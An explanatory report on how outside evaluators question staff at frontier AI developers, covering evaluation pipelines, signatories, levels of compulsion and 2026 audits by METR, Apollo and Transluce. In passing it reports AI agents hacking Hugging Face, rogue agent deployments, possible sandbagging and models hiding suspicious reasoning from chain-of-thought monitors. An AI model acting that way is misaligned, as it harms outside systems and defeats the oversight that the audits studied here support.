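# Questioning the staff behind AI safety evaluations: what auditors may ask and who can compel an answer

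## What would it mean to question the people behind a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation is a test or structured judgement of whether an AI model could cause serious harm, together with the report of the result. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, run these evaluations on their own models and use the results when deciding whether to release them. Outsiders mostly check this work by reading the published report, though the company may also share internal records and answer questions in writing. This is a document-only review as long as no outsider talks to an individual inside the company.

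An outside reviewer could also question the evaluation staff, meaning the employees who design, run, interpret, write up or approve an evaluation. AI auditing researchers already treat such interviews as an ordinary source of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the non-public information that auditors should receive, along with model internals, training processes and governance records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) classes them as operational information, along with incident records and internal test outputs. The practical details of questioning depend on whom the auditor wants to hear from and what, if anything, obliges that person to answer.

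### From test design to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company evaluates whether a new model could carry out cyberattacks. The work starts with a threat model, an account of how the AI model could contribute to severe harm, and a capability threshold that marks the point of serious danger. The upper threshold for cybersecurity, "Critical", covers among other things a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat model. A team then builds or adopts tests that stand in for the real capability, and sets in advance the score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold.

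This stage should leave a test specification, a scoring rubric and some written argument that the test measures the right thing. The argument is the hardest part to check. Cybersecurity tests are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a purpose-built system and retrieve hidden text. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, suggests in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that reviewers ask whether such exercises measure real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving.

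Engineers then run the tests, leaving behind prompts, model outputs, scores and configuration settings. In principle, an outsider could repeat the run from these, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that documentation complete enough for this is often difficult to achieve. When outsiders do repeat a run, they often find subtle problems, such as mistakes in the original implementation or results that shift with a small change in the prompt. A reviewer who reads only the test's design cannot catch these problems. A score sheet also won't show that an engineer dropped a broken task or restarted a failed run unless the engineer recorded it.

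A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. Trying to get the model's best performance is called elicitation. OpenAI tests at the highest-capability settings, using a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The company still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

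Staff decide how far to push a model before they stop testing, and they sometimes stop early. The public safety policy history kept by Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, where testers take the best of several attempts. Staff had recorded the gaps in an internal report, and the company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. An auditor with that report could have found the gaps without an interview, but might have needed one to learn why they arose.

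OpenAI staff then compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as testing by outside experts. OpenAI describes this as a holistic judgement in which the scores are one input, and it commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning. Scores seem less decisive than they used to be. When Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, it conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

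If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, on how harm could still occur, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group uses it to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides on release. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic collects internal feedback on weak methods and missing evidence in each draft report and sends it to the executives who approve the final text. An auditor would learn a good deal from those comments. Anthropic commits to giving external reviewers the report, but makes no such commitment about the feedback.

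In 2026, OpenAI publicly took a model called Astra through part of this sequence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that after further evaluations the company believed Astra did meet the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Between those dates, people at OpenAI had to choose which further tests would settle the question and decide when they had enough evidence. An auditor might reasonably want to ask them about both decisions.

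### Who signs

A signatory, in the strict sense, is a named person who approves or certifies an evaluation, or the decision based on it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies identify offices and committees, but neither names a signatory in this sense.

At Anthropic, under the version of the policy in effect since July 8, 2026, "internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for implementing the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and give final approval. They then share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's conduct. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the claim that Anthropic's models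 add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Risk Reports do not accompany every release, but the Responsible Scaling Officer is also responsible for approving decisions to develop or deploy a model.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or "a person designated by them" makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, so an outsider cannot tell from the framework alone who made a given decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI (2025) has also said the committee has authority to delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns.

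Legally, the company answers as an organization. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The framework assigns responsibility for compliance to two corporate entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. It lists individual officers, such as the head of preparedness and the general counsel, only by title, and mainly as people who may propose changes to the document.

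Google DeepMind has a similar policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, includes version 3.0 of it among the twelve published developer policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies do not name the people who did the work, and neither company asks the engineer who ran a test, or the analyst who wrote it up, to vouch for the result by name. There are fair reasons to keep such names out of a public document, since staff change jobs and publicity can bring harassment. But an auditor could receive the names in confidence, and would need them to arrange interviews. Other employees also have relevant knowledge. Anthropic commits to sharing its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, many of whom could judge whether a report matches what they have seen.

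The list would need regular updating. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported OpenAI's statement that it was rewriting the framework. The same month, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had distributed the Preparedness team's work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. On either account, the people who designed a test may have moved to other work by the time an auditor asks about it.

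### Who may ask, and what they may demand

An auditor is an outside body, whatever its legal status, that uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims or practices. Private auditors have no power of their own over a developer or its staff. They get only what the company agrees to give. Brundage and colleagues note that this usually happens under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Private auditors' leverage is that they can decline to endorse the company's claims, which may matter a lot if customers, insurers or regulators want the endorsement, but very little otherwise. A company's internal auditors may have wider access than any outsider, but they report to its board.

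Government evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of the state. Official status may help them gain access, but testing models is a different job from enforcing law, and without a statute behind them these evaluators also depend on the developer's consent. Regulators do enforce law, but they may demand only what their statute allows, so a regulator with a right to documents does not automatically have a right to interviews.

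A court can order a particular person to appear and answer questions under oath, but only within a case or an investigation, and only on matters relevant to it. Courts are therefore a powerful way to establish what happened after something has gone wrong, but poorly suited to routine checks on a model that nobody has yet complained about.

### Five levels of questioning

Obligations to answer vary in strength and can fall on the company or on the individual. The table gives the usual position in legal systems like those of the United States and the United Kingdom, though particular contracts and statutes differ.

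| Level | Who owes the duty | What follows a refusal | What follows a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions to the company | The company, so far as it has promised to answer | The auditor reports the gap or withholds a conclusion | Damage to the company's reputation, and possibly a claim for breach of contract or misrepresentation |
| Voluntary interview | Nobody | The auditor can report that the person declined | Usually no legal penalty, unless the lie amounts to fraud; the employer may discipline the person |
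| Personnel access by contract | The company, to the auditor | A claim against the company, or the end of the audit | Contractual remedies against the company; no perjury |
| Personnel access by statute | The company, under the law | Whatever penalty the statute sets, normally on the company | An offence if the statute or a general law on false statements covers the answer |
| Sworn testimony under legal compulsion | The individual | Contempt of court, with a fine or jail, unless the person has a lawful ground to refuse | Prosecution for perjury |

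Written answers come from the company, often after managers and lawyers have edited them, and the auditor may never learn who supplied the facts. Anthropic's commitment to its external reviewers is of this kind, and it is loosely worded. The company expects to "invest some time in answering follow-up questions". An evaluator can get a firmer commitment with an assurance checklist, a list of the assumptions its conclusion depends on, which the developer confirms in writing. If an assumption later proves false, the evaluator can point to that confirmation.

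In an interview, the auditor questions a staff member directly and can follow up a vague answer on the spot. The staff member may decline to answer unless a contract or law says otherwise. Personnel access obliges the company to make its staff available, but it does not oblige each person to answer. A company could satisfy a loosely written clause by sending a well-briefed manager instead of the engineer the auditor wanted to see. The engineer has normally signed nothing with the auditor, so any pressure to speak has to come from the employer, which may prefer the silence. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with access close to that of an employee, is better placed because much of the questioning happens in the course of ordinary work.

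A company can't negotiate away access that a statute requires. The auditor may still be a private body. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to examine the largest developers. Legislators who want individual employees to answer questions must provide for that separately and decide whether lying to a private auditor counts as lying to the state.

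Compelled testimony means answers that a person is legally bound to give, with a penalty for refusing or lying. At this level, the duty to answer falls on the engineer personally. A witness can still withhold confidential communications with lawyers made to obtain legal advice (legal privilege), and in many countries can refuse to incriminate themselves. To prove perjury, a prosecutor must also show that the witness knew the statement was false. That might be possible if the witness claimed that a test took place when it did not. It would be much harder if the witness claimed that the elicitation was good enough, which is the sort of judgement many evaluations now depend on.

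## How do outside reviewers question staff today?

In 2026, outside evaluators could question frontier developers' staff only by agreement, on terms that varied considerably between companies and sometimes within one company. Early in the year, they worked mostly from documents and written answers. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let evaluators work on their premises, and one of those evaluators had publicly complained about how little OpenAI let it see.

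### Written questions to four companies

The widest of these exercises produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, with an assessment window of February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how quickly capabilities were improving.

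At least part of this information came as written answers to a questionnaire. METR reused the questionnaire when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, and OpenAI sent updated answers on its key claims. METR evidently had some direct contact with staff as well, because it thanks staff at all four companies for working through the process with it. Still, each company decided what to share. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts METR could disclose.

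The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made small edits in response to their comments. METR considered this a real improvement on earlier arrangements, but OpenAI's communications and legal team later had to review and approve what METR published about the June test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The companies kept two other forms of control over the Frontier Risk Report. They could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report therefore omits some interesting supporting details without a note. A company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. As a result, readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and left, and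 METR had to negotiate over redactions knowing that a company could leave without public embarrassment.

METR reports that its dependence on good working relationships with developers led it to offer the silent exit and to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It says that, for the same reason, it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A careful author might cut such claims anyway, but since METR attributes the cuts to its need for good relations, a flattering claim with equally thin support might have been more likely to stay in. METR stands by its conclusions and asks for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and the public. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

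Reviews of a single company's risk report have worked in much the same way. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and other materials. METR had already interviewed key Anthropic employees for a review in 2025.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior while its own investigation was still under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They published their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on August 26.

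OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. In its first report to the company, the team raised questions about how staff had put the datasets together, and OpenAI invited the researchers back on August 5 and 6 to settle them and run further experiments. In a second report, the team pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI then arranged a third visit, on August 15 and 16, and provided a fuller set of transcripts. The team discovered only on that last visit that it had misread a label recurring in the agents' messages, taking an agent's name for a phase of a project. The error was small, but a report written after the original two days would presumably have contained it.

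OpenAI staff answered the team's questions and collected data on request, and the researchers describe the company as very forthcoming. On the five levels of questioning, this was one or more voluntary interviews. Despite this access, the inquiry was narrow. OpenAI set the period under study, June 26 to July 13, and the inquiry addressed seven agreed questions. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

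For anyone interested in questioning evaluation staff, those exclusions matter more than the number of days. The researchers could ask how the agents had behaved, which they could also study in the transcripts. The agreed scope left out how OpenAI's staff had investigated the incident and what they proposed to change, though an interviewer might have learned more about both from staff than from any transcript.

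Under METR's standard policy, the team took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyze the data. METR's other funding includes about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but the company could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty into the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented. They knew that a report that went badly for OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and they acknowledge that this influenced how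 they drafted and redacted the report. They stand by the substance, as with the Frontier Risk Report.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticized the inquiry for its short visits and its reliance on AI agents to read the evidence. Greenblatt had himself written in August that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, concluded that the study was incomplete. That seems right, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, far more than three people could read in six days. The criticism doesn't show that their main findings were wrong, but they could have missed things that a larger team with more time would have caught.

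### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

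Reuters reported that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. If that works as described, a METR researcher could ask the engineer who produced an odd result about it without agreeing on a list of questions or booking a meeting with a manager. But this encouragement doesn't guarantee private staff interviews, which METR had publicly asked developers to allow the day before.

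Customer data, model architecture (the internal design of the AI system) and legally privileged information remain off limits. These exclusions are understandable, but each may keep auditors from learning something relevant to safety. Records of real misuse may contain customer data, and if lawyers helped review an incident, an employee might be unable to answer the auditor's most important questions about it.

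METR got much better publication terms than before. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld material. Reuters reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers published, although one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

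The new terms may not yet apply to everything METR writes about Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. The review covered a report from August, so the two sides may have agreed its terms before October.

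METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the highest tier also get employee-like access and have similar publication rights.

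SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic has kept the right to withhold approval for publication altogether, although a narrower right to remove dangerous details would address the risk of publishing a text about biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October.

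Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But it chooses its own evaluators, as OpenAI does, and experts told Reuters that this practice raises doubts about the evaluators' independence. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, though those inspectors do not need the bank's invitation.

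### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly promised employee-like access on September 12. Ten days later, the company had not named a partner or set terms of access, Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behavior or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as listing "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work" among the available resources.

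Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed known rules on talking to staff. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the systems that control them. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The parties must keep a record of formal conversations.

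Apollo also says it can't publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team stopped a test early. Apollo could publish this if it found evidence in the logs or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but could not report what the engineer had said.

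This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken and a formal statement gives readers something to hold the company to. But it largely turns an interview back into a written question to the company, which can take its time wording the answer. The engineer's statement is then useful mainly as a lead, and its value depends on how many records Apollo can search to confirm it.

Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed publicly about access to records. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, 2026, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) gives more detail. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI,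 replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts and monitoring systems, had contact with staff, and could ask for more.

Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet judge who is right. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavorable. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety research group, predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. More conversations with staff would not solve the problem on their own, because Apollo needs records or OpenAI's confirmation before it can publish what it hears.

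Transluce's pilot is closer to a review of safety evaluations themselves. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December 2026, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI has agreed to provide researchers who can explain the context. It must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace.

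Transluce has editorial control over its report, except that OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. The current inquiry largely excludes the people who make release decisions, but OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up in early 2027 with a project of about eight weeks that would cover how evaluation results inform those decisions.

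METR's assignment at OpenAI is narrower than its role at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. To thezvi this looks like contract work, and it is hard to see as an audit, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

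Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. This fits the parts of OpenAI's announcement that thezvi quotes, which promise Apollo and Transluce access to researchers but list only models, data and records for METR. Goodfire must also talk to OpenAI's researchers in order to help them, but those conversations serve a different purpose. Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, which might show what employees tell one another. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed likewise argued that the arrangements made it easy for the company to hide things.

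OpenAI responded that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Altman's September promise was still unfulfilled as of December 5, 2026.

### If an employee declines to answer

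None of these engagements involved statutory access to personnel or sworn testimony, the two highest levels of questioning. The table gives the closest level for each main engagement. The consequences of a refusal are partly inferred from the terms described above, because the parties have not published full contracts.

| Engagement | Closest level | If an employee declined |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Written questions to the company | The company could find someone else to supply the answer, or leave a gap for METR to weigh |
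| Hugging Face inquiry | Voluntary interview | The team could ask a colleague or search the transcripts |
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary interview, alongside agreed access to systems | METR could look for the answer in internal systems and publish any effect on its findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Personnel access by contract, limited to staff OpenAI selects | Apollo could propose another employee and explain the limitation publicly |
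| Transluce at OpenAI | Personnel access by contract, limited to researchers who provide context | Transluce could escalate the problem and report how it affected the work |
| METR at OpenAI | Mainly a review of records | METR would depend on the records of the training run |

The evaluator could never punish the employee for refusing to answer, and the employer might not want to if the answer was likely to be embarrassing. Even if a company had promised access to particular people, an evaluator that hopes to be invited back is unlikely to sue over a broken promise. Publishing the refusal is a more realistic remedy.

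Whether reviewers can even report a refusal depends on their agreement with the company. METR's right to publish findings about Anthropic's practices should allow it to report a pattern of employees declining to talk. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work, possibly including an account of a particular refusal. During the Frontier Risk Report, a company that disliked a question could have withdrawn without METR telling anyone.

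At OpenAI, the evaluators may more often face the opposite problem, where an employee is willing to talk but the company hasn't approved them. Apollo must tell OpenAI about the contact before listening to the employee, and that could be enough to make a nervous employee change their mind.

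## What can questioning reveal that documents do not?

In August 2025, Anthropic sent METR a draft report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR eventually agreed. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the reviewers tried to check the company's answers against what its employees knew. It is one of the few public records of such an attempt at a frontier developer.

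METR started with good documents, including the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind a ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. It also received written answers to its questions.

### The assurance checklist and the single interview

Early in the review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist and give a brief reason for each answer. METR had first used such a checklist when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5, and reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its test results.

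One assumption on Anthropic's list was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities. Another was that no version of the model had deliberately done badly on a test during training, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught any that did. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it had held back nothing else that researchers would consider essential. An outsider who only tests the finished model can't establish most of this, so the reviewer has to rely on the company's word.

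METR sought two checks on Anthropic's answers. It asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. After reading the answers, METR also asked to hold structured interviews with employees who had not seen them. Those employees couldn't simply repeat the official answers, and a mismatch would suggest that the company had misrepresented something or that one part of it didn't know what another was doing. The two checks conflict, though, because an employee who has read the checklist can no longer be used for these interviews.

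Anthropic agreed to the interviews and posted an open call in its Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge. METR could privately contact the volunteers and other employees to arrange one-on-one meetings. By the time it published the review on October 28, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose beliefs were broadly consistent with the company's answers.

Questioning staff is a promising method that METR barely got to try. A consistent account from one employee makes it a little less likely that Anthropic told METR something that much of its staff knew to be false. It is much weaker evidence about facts that only a few people know, such as the details of how a particular model was trained, and METR does not specify what the employee worked on.

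### How "negligible" became "may not have been negligible"

The review does record an important correction on a point few employees would have known about. Anthropic and METR both relied partly on reading the model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. This method can fail if training penalizes a model for writing down suspicious reasoning, because the model may learn to stop writing it down while continuing to behave badly. METR's checklist therefore included the assumption that training had not directly penalized such reasoning.

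Anthropic initially indicated that it had placed negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the risk report and later published information about how it had handled the problem in several models.

The correction was directly relevant to METR's main disagreement with the report. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory have misaligned habits that never appeared in its written reasoning, and that training pressure made this more plausible. METR still considered significant sabotage unlikely, largely because the model wasn't very capable, but was slightly less confident in that conclusion than it would otherwise have been.

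This correction came from a follow-up question to the company, and METR does not credit it to the employee interview. METR received some follow-up answers in writing and others in calls with staff, and does not specify how it received this one. If the answer came in writing, a document-only review would also have caught the error, provided that the reviewer asked for the details behind a reassuring answer.

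There is also no sign that Anthropic lied. Whoever completed the checklist may have believed the first answer. Interviewing the engineers who set up the training might have uncovered the problem sooner, but they might have shared the mistaken belief until someone looked at the data.

METR asked follow-up questions on four other subjects, with mixed results. Anthropic provided evidence on how accurate its monitoring was and on a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. It explained how it estimated the growth in computing power between models, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage. That answer does not cover concerns that employees kept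 to themselves or shared only with colleagues.

The exchange as a whole improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. Much of the improvement came because Anthropic had to answer someone who had read the whole argument and could ask again.

### A survey of 16 employees

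Some evaluations produce no test scores for an outsider to check. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling of most of the tests it used to measure whether they could do research autonomously. In its risk report that month, Anthropic therefore based its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how the company ran the survey.

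The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at zero would have chosen the same answer, which makes the responses a coarse basis for claiming that catastrophic risk is very low.

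METR also thought that the survey's framing could lead employees to understate what the model could do, though it considered it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose. The title named the safety level at stake, and the opening line told respondents that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

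Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five by direct message, but apparently not with the employees who had given the reassuring answer. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

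When METR asked about this, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

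METR could check the survey's questions and how Anthropic had summarized the answers, but it received only summaries of the company's conversations with the five employees, so it could not check what was said in them. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation with their employer than in a survey. METR's account of its process describes written correspondence and a shared Slack channel with Anthropic staff, but no interviews with the respondents.

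Interviews would have been useful here and taken little effort. An auditor could have asked each of the five what they had first meant, what the company then wrote to them, and whether they had changed their mind about the model or only about the definition of the threshold. Copies of the direct messages would have answered some of these questions too. Either source would have been better than a summary written by the company, whose conclusion depended on the answers.

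Interviews would not have fixed the deeper problem that people often misjudge how much AI can do for them. METR was skeptical of the survey partly because of its own 2025 trial. According to the trial's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but it made them 19% slower.

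The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The gap between what people believed and what happened is more worrying for anyone who relies on staff opinion. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents reported that AI tools had made them a median of three times faster, and METR again gave reasons to doubt the size of such estimates. An honest employee could make the same error in a private interview.

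METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research, rather than on the survey. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It recommended that future surveys use more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%.

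### Interviews alongside internal data

METR had far better access when it examined the same subject in Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026. Its researchers spent 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, reviewing internal data about training, computing power and unreleased models. They also interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

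The disputed claim concerned an early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic would reach it when AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In the public version of the August report, the company acknowledged a significant speedup, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speedup there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

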